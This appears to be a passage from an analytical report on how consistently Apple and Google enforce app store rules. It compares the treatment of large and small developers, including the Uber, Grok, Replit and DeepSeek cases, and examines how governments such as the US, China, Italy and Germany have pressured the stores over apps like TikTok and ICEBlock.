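Apple probably treats large companies more leniently, but the difference is more in how it deals with them than in what finally happens to their apps. Apple may meet with the head of a large company or give the company several chances to fix its app, while it may send a small developer a letter without explaining what was wrong. But Apple also lets most small developers fix their apps, and it has removed at least one very popular app without any publicly known warning. Google's decisions are rarely public, so there is little to compare.

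According to heise online, even before the Grok affair people had voiced the suspicion that apps from Meta, the owner of Facebook, were treated more leniently.

A store is inconsistent if it responds differently to two developers who break the same rule to a similar degree. This is hard to establish because two breaches are rarely alike. Parler had 24 hours to respond and xAI had weeks, but Apple said it had already warned Parler several times about similar failures. Treatment can be unequal even when both apps stay in the store, for example if only one developer gets an explanation and another month to comply.

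### The cases side by side

The table covers only Apple's decisions. It leaves out ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, because Apple removed it under government pressure.

| App | Breach | Company | Warning | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2015 | Identified erased iPhones and hid this from Apple | Large | Private, from Apple's chief executive | Not known | Stayed |
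| Parler, 2021 | Posts that encouraged violence | Small | Private, then leaked | 24 hours | Removed for about three months |
| Anything, 2025–26 | Ran programs that it had generated | Small | Private | About three months | Removed |
| Replit, 2026 | Ran programs that it had generated | Larger | Private | About four months | Stayed |
| v0, 2026 | Similar features | Larger | None reported | None needed | Stayed |
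| X and Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Large | Private | A month at most | Both stayed |
| 47 apps in the Tech Transparency Project's test, January 2026 | Could show women naked or in minimal clothing | Various | Known for some | Not known | Apple removed 28 |
| Talkie, November 2026 | Sexual content | Large audience | None known | Not known | Removed |

Apps that write software offer the closest comparison between large and small companies. Apple applied its rule on downloaded code to Anything and Replit within the same few months, but it removed Anything and later approved Replit, a much bigger business. It reportedly took no action against v0, which belongs to Vercel, another well-funded company.

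Favouritism would explain why Apple treated Replit more leniently than Anything, but Apple may have had other reasons. People had used Anything to publish thousands of apps in the App Store, which could have made it a more urgent problem for the review team. Replit also went four months without an update, so any leniency towards it was limited.

The image apps offer a second comparison, with even closer timing. In the same month that Apple negotiated with xAI, it removed 28 of the 47 iPhone apps that the Tech Transparency Project had found, about 60%. The rest stayed, some after a warning. X and Grok also stayed, but they count as one observation because they had the same owner and Apple dealt with them together. If they had faced the same odds as the apps on the list, their chance of staying would have been about 40%, which is far too high for the outcome to prove special treatment.

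Grok's breach was probably worse than the typical app's, which would strengthen the critics' case. Grok posted its pictures publicly, and some of them showed children.

The way cases become public also distorts the table. The press reported Apple's warning to Uber two years after it happened, and its warning to xAI more than two months after, because readers care about Uber and Elon Musk. It has little reason to report a private warning to the maker of an obscure photo editor. Apple told two members of Congress in 2021 that it sent developers thousands of messages in a typical week to help them resolve problems. So private warnings are normal, and small developers surely receive far more of them than the table suggests.

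### Apple's warning to Uber

Uber is the clearest example of a large company that deceived Apple's reviewers and kept its app in the store. In 2014 it was losing money to fraud in China and elsewhere. According to an Uber statement quoted in Lui (2017), *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*, drivers earned bonuses by requesting rides from bogus accounts on stolen phones. Fraudsters could erase a phone and open a new account.

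Uber's engineers responded with "fingerprinting", a small piece of code that let the company recognise an iPhone even after someone had deleted the app and erased the device. Apple's rules prohibited this. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, believed that wiping an iPhone should remove every trace of the owner's identity.

Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told the engineers to hide the code from Apple. They drew a "geofence" around Apple's headquarters in California so that the app behaved differently for anyone who examined it there. Apple found out, and Cook summoned Kalanick to a meeting in early 2015. The Loop's *Tim Cook threatened to kick Uber out of the App Store* (2017) quotes a New York Times profile of Kalanick, in which Cook begins the meeting by saying, "So, I've heard you've been breaking some of our rules." Cook said Apple would remove the app unless Uber stopped the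 deception, and Kalanick gave in.

The privacy breach was smaller than the first headlines suggested. Bracy explains in *NYTs silently corrects Uber story, but company still faces privacy outrage* that the Times originally wrote that Uber had been "tracking" iPhones after their owners deleted the app. The Times then changed this to "identifying and tagging" and described the practice as fraud detection. Recognising a returning phone is very different from following its owner around a city, which Uber denied doing. The correction did not change the account of the geofence.

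Uber's geofence, aimed at Apple's own building, makes its case comparable to that of the disguised deepfake apps of 2026. Apple removed 19 of those apps in November, with no reported prior warning. The harsher response could be justified because fake pornography does more harm than fraud detection, but the dishonesty towards Apple was much the same in both cases.

The threat worked, but a small developer would struggle to get such a meeting. Apple's chief executive told Kalanick in person what Uber was accused of and what it had to do about it. Phillip Shoemaker, Apple's former head of app review, described an expulsion letter that did not even identify the app.

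### Apple's promise of equal treatment

Cook told a House antitrust hearing in July 2020 that Apple treated every developer the same. Apple's written guidelines do apply to all developers, but its business dealings with them have differed.

The committee had obtained emails about a 2016 deal in which Apple agreed to take 15% of subscriptions sold through Amazon's Prime Video app. Apple's usual rate at the time was 30% in a subscriber's first year. Cook replied that other companies could have the same terms if they met the conditions. But few companies have a video service like Amazon's, so in practice the conditions favoured large ones.

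More evidence emerged in 2021 at the trial of Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple. In internal emails from 2018, Apple employees described the streaming service Hulu as one of a selected set of developers with a tool for cancelling and refunding customers' subscriptions. Other developers had to send customers who wanted a cancellation or refund to Apple.

The House committee's staff had by then published their report on competition in digital markets. Shoemaker told them that apps competing with Apple's own services tended to have trouble in review. This inequality depends on what an app competes with rather than its owner's size, so even a large company such as Spotify, which competes with Apple Music, could suffer from it.

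After the Amazon deal and the Hulu emails, a general assurance from Apple is weak evidence that it enforces its safety rules evenly. But neither the deal nor the emails show that Apple excuses large companies that break those rules. The Amazon discount was a business deal, and Apple could offer it while still enforcing its ban on pornography evenly.

### Why might Apple spare a large company's app?

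Apple and Google could have good reasons for sparing a large company's app, as well as less defensible ones. These reasons would lead to different decisions, so the known cases can help distinguish them.

One legitimate reason to treat a large app more leniently is that it has more lawful uses. This explains Apple's patience with X better than its patience with the Grok app. If lawful use were the deciding factor, Apple should have been noticeably tougher on Grok than on X. Apple did press Grok for longer, but it never removed the app from its store.

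Apple may also expect a large company to fix its app faster, though the cases give little evidence that large companies do. Two little-known developers whose apps the Tech Transparency Project tested made fixes quickly, while fixing Grok took several attempts.

Apple may also hesitate to remove popular apps because doing so inconveniences more people. That concern is not decisive, at least when the harm involves children, since Apple removed Talkie worldwide even though it had millions of users. A very popular app from a tiny company would be a stronger test. If Apple treated it as patiently as it treated Grok, audience size would explain its leniency better than the owner's power.

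Uber's case counts against the explanation critics mention most, that Apple is protecting its commission. Apple takes a commission on digital purchases but not on car rides, so it had little commission to lose by removing Uber. It presumably earned commission from Talkie and removed it anyway. Commission could still make a difference in closer cases, where nobody at Apple has to decide openly to favour revenue over safety. For example, an employee who is unsure about a profitable app may ask for another opinion.

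Fear of lawsuits may make Apple more lenient. Musk's companies were suing Apple throughout January 2026, partly over delays to Grok's updates, and removing Grok would have given their lawyers a far more dramatic example. But Apple rejected a Grok update that month and threatened to remove the app, so the lawsuit did not fully deter it. Replit's chief executive also said he was willing to go to court, and Apple later approved the app's update. Apple has not explained the approval, so the timing may be a coincidence.

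Apple could settle much of this by publishing anonymous data on every live app that it finds in breach of its content rules. For each one, outsiders would need:

- the guideline and the seriousness of the breach
- rough bands for the number of users and the commission
- the date of the first warning and any deadline
- the number of attempts the developer had
- the outcome

With enough cases, researchers could compare apps that broke the same rule and had similar audiences but earned Apple very different amounts. They could also check whether developers who had threatened to sue got more time to comply. A list of removals alone would not work for this, because it would omit the apps that Apple warned but did not remove.

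Outsiders could try a smaller version now by checking whether the apps that stayed in the store had more users or earned more than those Apple removed. They could use the Tech Transparency Project's lists of the apps it found and AppMagic's estimates of their downloads and revenue. With only 47 apps, the answer would be rough, and a fair comparison would have to separate apps that produced nudity from those that stopped at swimwear. But a store could not justify favouring popular apps by assuming that they are safer, since Daffalla and colleagues found no link between popularity and safety among face-swap apps.

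### Musk's complaint that Apple favours OpenAI

Musk has made the opposite accusation, that Apple holds Grok back. On 11 August 2025 he asked on X why Apple refused to put X or Grok in the App Store's "Must Have" section, although X was the top news app and Grok ranked fifth among all apps. He also wrote that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place (Fortune, 2025). Apple replied that the App Store was designed to be fair and free of bias.

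X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI two weeks later in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the companies alleged, among other things, that Apple had manipulated its store's rankings and delayed its approval of Grok's updates, so that fewer people in Texas downloaded their apps. They also pointed out that neither X nor Grok was in the "Must Have" section on 24 August.

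The rest of the lawsuit concerned the iPhone's own software. Apple had built ChatGPT into its assistant, Siri, and the other AI features it calls Apple Intelligence. iPhone owners could download any chatbot, but only ChatGPT worked through Siri. MacRumors' *Elon Musk Sues Apple and OpenAI Over Alleged App Store Conspiracy* (2025) reports that xAI also complained of losing access to data from iPhone users that it could have used to train Grok. xAI blamed the arrangement for its failure to win more than a few per cent of the chatbot market.

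Musk's claim about first place was wrong. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had briefly topped the chart earlier that year, as X users soon pointed out. This does not answer the complaint about the "Must Have" section, because Apple's staff choose those apps. But featuring an app there is a recommendation, and Apple had an obvious reason not to recommend Grok that August, because xAI had added sexualised companion characters to it a month earlier.

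The allegation about delayed updates was the more serious one. Apple was misusing its power as a regulator if it slowed Grok's review to help its partner OpenAI, but it was doing its job if reviewers were worried about the new characters. Outsiders could not tell which was the case. Apple's internal messages and its review times for other chatbots could have shown the reason, so the lawsuit mattered even to people with no interest in Musk's disputes.

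On 30 September 2025, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers said that the agreement with OpenAI was not exclusive and did not harm competition, according to PYMNTS's *Apple, OpenAI Push to Dismiss Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). They called the claims "speculation upon speculation", as quoted in heise online's *Competition at the top of the charts*. Both sides may have had a point about exclusivity, since Apple was free to add other chatbots and was discussing Google's Gemini, but at the time of the lawsuit it had added only ChatGPT.

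Judge Mark Pittman let the case go ahead in November 2025. In the order, which 9to5Mac reproduces, he said the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial. He added that the order should not be read as a view of the merits. It gave Musk only what CTV News called a preliminary victory.

Musk's companies then asked for OpenAI's source code, but the court refused. It also criticised the number of requests and disputes, according to 9to5Mac's *Judge denies Musk's bid to force OpenAI to hand over source code*.

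On 14 September 2026, X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) told the court that they had resolved their claims against Apple. Pittman granted their request to dismiss the claims the same day, "with prejudice", which means that the companies cannot bring them again (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The filing contained no reasons and no mention of a settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

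SpaceXAI and Apple reached a confidential antitrust settlement. OpenAI asked to see it, but the court ruled that it was not relevant to the claims against OpenAI, which continue (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Because the settlement took Apple out of the case, no court has decided whether Apple favoured ChatGPT in its store, and one is unlikely to do so soon.

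The secrecy of the settlement matters to other developers. Apple may have paid Musk's companies, paid nothing, or promised something about how it reviews or promotes their apps. A private promise of quicker review would be the kind of special treatment that small developers suspect. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the settlement affects how Apple's reviewers will respond the next time Grok breaks a rule. If Apple published its review times, anyone could check whether Grok's updates were approved faster after September.

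Musk's complaint and his critics' complaint can both be true. Apple could have been slow to promote Grok because it had a partnership with OpenAI, and slow to remove it because Musk was powerful and already in court.

### Apple's stake in the apps it reviews

Apple reviews chatbots from companies that are also its suppliers and competitors. OpenAI has been a partner since June 2024, when the two companies announced the ChatGPT integration. Google became a more important partner in January 2026, when the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own AI models on Gemini.

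These agreements give Apple a reason to be lenient with its partners' apps. If ChatGPT seriously broke the content rules, Apple would have to punish a product it had built into the iPhone, and customers would reasonably ask why Siri was still sending it their questions. There is no public evidence that Apple has relaxed a rule for OpenAI or Google, but its reviewers have never publicly had to decide whether to punish either company's chatbot.

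Apple's interests can also change quickly. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging "pervasive" theft of trade secrets to speed up OpenAI's own hardware plans (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). OpenAI had become Apple's partner, future competitor and opponent in court, while Apple's staff continued to review ChatGPT. The lawsuit makes simple favouritism less plausible, and it gives OpenAI a reason to worry that Apple might become too strict in reviewing its app.

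Google's conflict of interest is more direct than Apple's, because Google makes Gemini and runs the store through which most Android users get Gemini's rivals. A new chatbot company therefore needs approval from both Google, which sells a competing product, and Apple, which builds its assistant on that product.

Apple and Google could reduce the problem by keeping the staff who negotiate AI partnerships out of decisions about AI apps, and by letting an outsider check how they treat their partners' rivals. Shoemaker's account of app review suggests that Apple would find the outside check harder to accept.

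The European Union's Digital Markets Act might apply to part of the conflict. It lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, so it could in principle stop a phone maker from favouring one chatbot inside its operating system. But the Commission has never designated an assistant under the law, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). European broadcasters asked the Commission in March to include assistants such as Siri. In April, the Commission concluded from its first review that the law was already well suited to AI and needed no amendment.

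## How have governments influenced which apps stay in the stores?

Governments have influenced the stores through licensing rules, notices from regulators and informal demands, and in one case by promising not to enforce a law. Apple and Google do not always comply. In 2025 both refused a German regulator's request to block the chatbot DeepSeek. But that same year Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, within hours of a demand from the US Attorney General.

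Critics conclude that Apple and Google's relations with the Trump administration affect how they enforce their rules. The ICEBlock case supports this. The evidence that politics also protected Grok is much weaker, because Apple threatened to remove the app.

| App | What the government did | Legal basis | Store's stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 chatbot apps, China, 2023 | Required licences and, according to Apple, ordered removals | Rules on AI-generated content | Content illegal in China | Apple removed them; at least one returned the next day |
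| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Questioned DeepSeek, then blocked it | Data protection law | None known | The app left both stores; DeepSeek said it had withdrawn it |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Raised privacy concerns | Data protection law | None known | DeepSeek suspended downloads for about two months |
| DeepSeek, Germany, 2025 | Notified both stores of illegal content | Digital Services Act | None known | Both stores refused to block the app |
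| TikTok, United States, 2025 | Promised not to enforce a ban | Executive order | None known | Both stores restored the app |
| ICEBlock, United States, 2025 | Demanded removal | None known | Danger to officers | Apple removed it and similar apps |

This section includes TikTok and ICEBlock, although neither is an AI product, because they show how Apple and Google respond to pressure from the US government. The government could put the same kind of pressure on them over a chatbot.

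### China's licensing rules

China leaves the stores the least room for judgement. On 1 August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 apps with ChatGPT-style services from its Chinese App Store, according to data from the analytics firm Qimai reported in Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023) explained that some were wrapper apps that used ChatGPT and others were Chinese products. One of the removed apps had ranked ninth among paid apps.

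Apple told the developers that their apps included "content that is illegal in China". It urged them to get a licence from the industry ministry and to follow the country's rules on "deep synthesis", an official term for media that AI has generated or altered, which had been in force since January. According to TechNode, Apple also wrote that it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". A second set of rules, on generative AI services, took effect two weeks after the removals. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments had published them in July, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2023).

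Apple only had to check whether the developers of these chatbots had a licence, which is much easier than finding out whether a model behaves dangerously. A developer who has a licence can also return to the store quickly. Spark, a chatbot app from the Chinese company iFlytek, disappeared from the store on the Tuesday and returned on Wednesday morning, after iFlytek told investors that the app had been updated. A small developer whose app depended on an American model probably had a harder time.

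Licensing is therefore an effective way to control AI apps through a store, but it lets the licensing authority control what people can read and ask as well as safety. China uses that power broadly. Global Voices' *Censorship and isolation as China bans thousands of mobile apps* (2024) describes research that found more than 60% of the world's 100 most popular apps, including WhatsApp and YouTube, were unavailable or unusable on Chinese iPhones. Some AI companies now run separate products for the Chinese market, such as MiniMax's Xingye, the sister app of Talkie. Public reports do not show how many of the apps Apple removed in 2023 later got a licence and returned.

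### DeepSeek and three regulators

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose free chatbot topped download charts in January 2025, shortly after it released its R1 model. The chatbot sends what users type to servers in China. Three data protection authorities objected, but only the German one asked Apple and Google to block the app.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January to ask what personal data it collected, why, and where it kept them. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer, but its app disappeared from both stores in Italy within 24 hours. The Garante's head, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether this "was down to us or not".

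DeepSeek replied early, saying that it had removed the app itself, did not operate in Italy and was not subject to EU data protection law (Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*). The Garante found the answers inadequate and announced on 30 January that it had blocked DeepSeek (ThePrint's *Italy’s regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*). If DeepSeek did remove the app itself, this well-known case of a government getting an AI app out of the stores involved no decision by Apple or Google.

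DeepSeek's disappearance from the stores also did little to protect the data of Italians who already had the app. The Star's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025) reported that existing copies kept working, so the app could keep sending data to China. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the Garante's block as still in force.

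Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, dealt directly with DeepSeek and got it to change its chatbot. The AGCM was concerned that DeepSeek did not warn people clearly enough about "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek agreed to customise its service for Italian users and report on its progress within 120 days, or risk a fine of up to €10 million, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). By the end of April 2026, the chatbot showed a permanent warning in Italian under the chat window (AGCM, 2026). This warning reaches existing users, which removing the app from the stores would not do. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, which is harder to verify.

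In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended downloads in mid-February 2025 while it worked with the Personal Information Protection Commission (PBS, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). On 24 April, the commission announced its finding that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched in the country. The app returned four days later, on 28 April (Geo News, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025). By then, DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean but had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

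Of the three cases, only the German one tested the stores. On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did none of these, and it was hard to punish because it had no office in the EU. On 27 June, the commissioner therefore reported the whole app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal.

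According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, Google had said by August that it did not intend to remove DeepSeek, while Apple had not responded. Apple later refused as well. The commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit), gives no reasons for either refusal. The commissioner planned to file a complaint under Article 20, which goes to the platform itself, so the regulator would be asking Apple and Google to reconsider their own decisions, much as a rejected developer does.

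The stores had reasonable grounds for refusing. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis argues that Berlin used the wrong law. An Article 16 notice informs a platform of an allegation but does not oblige it to remove anything. Christakis also thinks the allegation was weak, because European guidelines do not treat a foreign company's direct collection of data from users as a "transfer". He would prefer binding orders under Article 9, which platforms could challenge in court, and would reserve them for companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate.

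It seems sensible for Apple and Google to wait for a binding order in Germany, since they have no special expertise in whether Chinese law protects German users and a court could examine the question in public. But if they do wait, they should be able to explain why they acted without an order elsewhere.

### The letters that brought TikTok back

The US government has also pressed the stores to carry an app that the law required them to drop. Congress had ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or have the app barred from American app stores from 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law that month. A store that broke the law risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, so the total could in theory have reached $850 billion.

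Apple and Google removed TikTok. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law until 5 April. The department confirmed this to both companies by letter on 30 January, but neither restored the app. Apple wrote to the department on 8 February and Google two days later. Attorney General Pam Bondi answered both on 11 February, in letters that the government later released (Bondi (2025), in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*). TikTok returned to both stores on 13 February, according to press reports quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166*.

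Bondi confirmed that the promise also covered ByteDance's other apps, and said that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims for the whole period. Her replies suggest that Apple and Google had wanted both assurances. Without the second, a later administration could have sued. The promise was also unusual because it excused conduct that had not happened yet, since the period had more than seven weeks left.

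Bondi went further when Trump extended the pause. On 5 April, she told Apple and Google that they had "committed no violation" of the law during a period that would end on 19 June. She also argued that the law did not limit the President's core powers over national security and foreign affairs (Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025)). Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that ten companies received such letters, including Microsoft and Oracle. One of its articles called the department's two main claims "astonishing in their breadth".

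Although the President wanted TikTok back in the stores, Apple and Google waited more than three weeks for written protection before restoring it. They were then carrying an app that a valid law prohibited, and their safety depended on the Attorney General's interpretation. This gave the administration a new way to influence both companies, whether or not anyone used it.

### The demand to remove ICEBlock

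ICEBlock let people report sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers and alerted other users within five miles. Apple approved it in April 2025, according to Novaknown's *Apple's ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026). Its developer, Joshua Aaron, said it gained more than a million users. In July, Bondi said on television that Aaron "better watch out", but the app stayed in the store.

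On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas and killed two detainees. The FBI's director said the gunman had searched for apps that track ICE agents, but officials did not say whether he had used one. Aaron thought the link made little sense because nobody needs an app to know that ICE agents work at an ICE facility.

Bondi announced on 2 October that her office had contacted Apple "demanding that they remove ICEBlock". Apple removed the app the same day. In an email that Aaron shared with the Associated Press, Apple told him that information from law enforcement showed the app broke the store's rules, because its purpose was to provide officers' locations "that can be used to harm such officers" (Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *ICEBlock creator devastated by Google, Apple decision to remove app*). Bondi's demand is an example of jawboning, informal government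 pressure on a private company to restrict or permit speech or products.

Apple also removed similar apps, including Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE activity. Eyes Up did not show officers' current locations, so Apple's explanation for removing ICEBlock does not fit it well. In November 2026 the government settled a lawsuit over Eyes Up, after a judge found that the government's demands had probably violated the creator's right to free speech (AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026)).

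ICEBlock had no Android version, but Google removed a similar app at about the same time for breaking its policies. Google said the Justice Department had not contacted it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* (2025). If so, Google may have applied its policy independently, or it may have seen what happened to Apple and acted before anyone asked, in which case the pressure on Apple also influenced Google without leaving any record.

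The removal hurt ICEBlock badly because it had no website. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, expected the service to die out eventually as people changed phones. StopICE.Net was much less exposed to app removals because it sends alerts by text message and over the web. Its more than 500,000 subscribers at the time did not need an app.

### What did Apple and Google have at stake?

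Apple had a great deal to lose from a dispute with the Trump administration because it makes most of its products in Asia, and tariffs could greatly raise its costs. In April 2025 Trump exempted smartphones from his steepest new tariffs on Chinese goods, but he had granted the exemption by order and could revoke it the same way. In August, Apple promised to spend another $100 billion in the United States. Trump said at the same event that companies manufacturing in the country would be exempt from a planned tariff on computer chips.

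Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, also courted Trump personally. He gave $1 million of his own money to the fund for Trump's second inauguration. His gifts to Trump included an inscribed piece of glass on a 24-karat gold base and a custom-made Mac Pro worth $5,999, according to index.vn's *Tim Cook to step down as Apple CEO*. He presented the glass at the White House in August 2025, about eight weeks before Apple removed ICEBlock.

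The Justice Department was meanwhile suing Apple for allegedly monopolising the smartphone market, in a case that began under President Biden. It had also won two antitrust cases against Google, over search and online advertising. Judges decide such cases, but the department chooses whether to settle and what remedies to request. Trump himself had sued Google's YouTube for suspending his account. Three days before ICEBlock disappeared, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle the lawsuit.

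John Ternus replaced Cook as chief executive on 1 September 2026, but this probably had little effect on Apple's dealings with Washington. Cook became executive chairman, a role that focuses on policy and relations with regulators, according to The Next Web's *Tim Cook is stepping down as Apple CEO after nearly 15 years*. The Associated Press reported that he was widely expected to help Apple stay on good terms with Trump (PBS's *Apple’s new CEO John Ternus takes over from Tim Cook*). Comparing Apple before and after the change therefore wouldn't clearly show how much Cook's connections mattered.

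Elon Musk's relations with Trump were less stable. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly in support of Trump, and ran the administration's cost-cutting effort until the end of May 2025. The two men quarrelled publicly in June but were friendly again by the end of the year. Musk therefore had an ally in the White House when Apple found in January 2026 that Grok broke its rules.

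### The companies' explanations and their critics

Apple says it removed ICEBlock for safety reasons. In its first public statement, it cited "information we've received from law enforcement about the safety risks" (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging*, 2025). In a July 2026 letter to Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, Apple said that concerns after the Dallas shooting, including some from the Trump administration, had prompted the removal (Sellers, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*, 2026).

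Apple therefore accepts that the government influenced it, but presents that influence as information rather than pressure. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) sceptically observed that Apple was never going to admit giving in. This is a fair point, so Apple's account is weak evidence on this question. The Department of Homeland Security, which also has an interest in the matter, praised Apple for preventing "further bloodshed" and criticised the media for describing the decision as a surrender.

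Raskin rejected Apple's explanation and asked for an independent review, according to *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations* (Alvarado, 2026). In their January letter about Grok, the three Democratic senators had also blamed such removals on pressure from the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security.

Republicans have complained too. In 2021, Lee and Buck questioned Apple about removing Parler. In January 2025, another Republican senator, Tom Cotton, warned that companies carrying TikTok could face "hundreds of billions of dollars" in liability, including from state attorneys general and shareholders. Cotton's warning is harder to dismiss as partisan because it was awkward for a president of his own party.

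Much of the public evidence about these decisions exists because politicians asked for it. Apple described the Parler, Grok and ICEBlock cases most fully in letters to members of Congress. But these critics chose which cases to ask about, so the evidence probably leaves out any app that the administration quietly persuaded a store to keep.

### Do political relations shape enforcement?

The claim is easier to test if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

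| If political relations shape enforcement | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The stores do what the administration wants, even when their own rules give weak support | Apple removed ICEBlock within hours and Eyes Up the next day | Apple and Google made Trump wait over three weeks for TikTok |
| They resist requests from people with less power over them | Neither removed X or Grok for the Democratic senators; both refused Berlin | Apple removed nudify apps in July 2026 after legal action and a demand from San Francisco |
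| They go easy on owners who are close to the President | X and Grok stayed in both stores | Apple rejected updates and threatened to remove Grok |
| An owner's treatment changes with his standing at the White House | xAI said Apple delayed Grok's updates in summer 2025 | Apple kept Grok in the store that summer, despite its sexualised characters |

The evidence best fits the first prediction. Apple kept ICEBlock in its store after Bondi's warning in July and for eight days after the shooting, then removed it on the day of the demand. It is hard to believe Apple would have done so that day without hearing from the Justice Department. The removal of Eyes Up is even stronger evidence, because the danger Apple described was much less relevant to an archive of old videos. Apple's staff may have removed everything related to ICE in a hurry, but a government demand would still have led them to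 act carelessly.

Apple may have removed ICEBlock for reasons unrelated to Trump. Tsai pointed out that Apple already banned apps that help drivers avoid drink-driving checkpoints, and he was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long. But Aaron noted that Apple's own Maps app lets drivers report police speed traps. Apple could have found a precedent for keeping or removing the app, so its rules alone do not explain why it removed it.

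The claim is weakest for Grok. Apple threatened to remove the app, which is hard to explain if it wanted to protect Musk because of his friendship with Trump. Apple kept the threat private, so it could not have satisfied the company's critics. Politics could still have made Apple more patient with Musk than with another owner, but Apple also negotiates with many developers who have no political connections.

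In August 2026 Apple acted much faster against a large app, the messaging service Telegram. It removed Telegram after detecting child sexual abuse material in a public group, and restored it soon afterwards. Telegram's chief executive accused a "takedown extortionist" of manipulating Apple (MacDailyNews' *Telegram CEO accuses 'takedown extortionist' of manipulating Apple* (2026)). Apple's treatment of Grok looks more lenient by comparison, since researchers had found sexualised images of children there too. But those researchers did not establish how many of the images were illegal, and Apple may have a stricter procedure for material that clearly is.

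Musk's quarrel with Trump should have been the best test of the fourth prediction. xAI added companion characters to Grok a few weeks after the quarrel began, which gave Apple a good reason to be strict when Musk no longer had Trump's protection. Apple kept the app in the store. xAI complained of slow approvals, but blamed them on Apple's partnership with OpenAI rather than on politics.

The explanation that fits more of the cases is a broader one, that Apple and Google pay most attention to whoever can seriously hurt them. In the United States that includes the President, but also courts and officials with a credible lawsuit. In China it is the government, which controls a major market and much of Apple's manufacturing. In 2019, after Chinese pressure, Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. That removal closely resembles the ICEBlock case, though the two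 governments are very different. A Berlin regulator with a non-binding notice had much less power over either company. The Kremlin also had little power over Apple in June 2026, when it demanded to know why Apple had removed apps made by the state-controlled company VK (Mendes (2026), in *Russia wants to know why Apple removed Russian apps*). Apple had already stopped selling its products in Russia four years earlier.

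This explanation is less dramatic than a trade of favours with Trump, but it is still worrying for AI safety. A government with enough power over the stores could get a harmful chatbot removed, but it could also get a harmless one removed or protect a harmful one from removal.

Timing alone cannot show why Apple removed ICEBlock. Apple had important business with the administration throughout 2025, so almost any decision it made would have come soon after a gift, a tariff announcement or a court filing. The eight weeks between Cook's visit to the White House and the removal therefore prove nothing by themselves. The few hours between Bondi's demand and the removal are much stronger evidence, but they show only that the demand prompted Apple to act. Apple could have acted just as quickly because it feared retaliation or because the Justice Department had given it alarming new evidence.

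People can also adapt the political explanation to fit almost any outcome. Apple removed Parler, an app popular with Trump's supporters, in January 2021, while he was still president. Someone who believes that Apple serves whoever is in power could treat this as evidence against that view, or could say that Apple was already trying to please the next administration.

The information Bondi's department gave Apple on 2 October 2025 would be better evidence than any of these dates. Apple's explanation becomes much more believable if the department supplied specific information that ICEBlock had put officers in danger. If the department repeated what Bondi had said on television, the demand was the only new thing Apple had to act on. The independent review that Raskin wants could compare the department's information with Apple's internal messages and try to find out why Eyes Up was on the same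 list.

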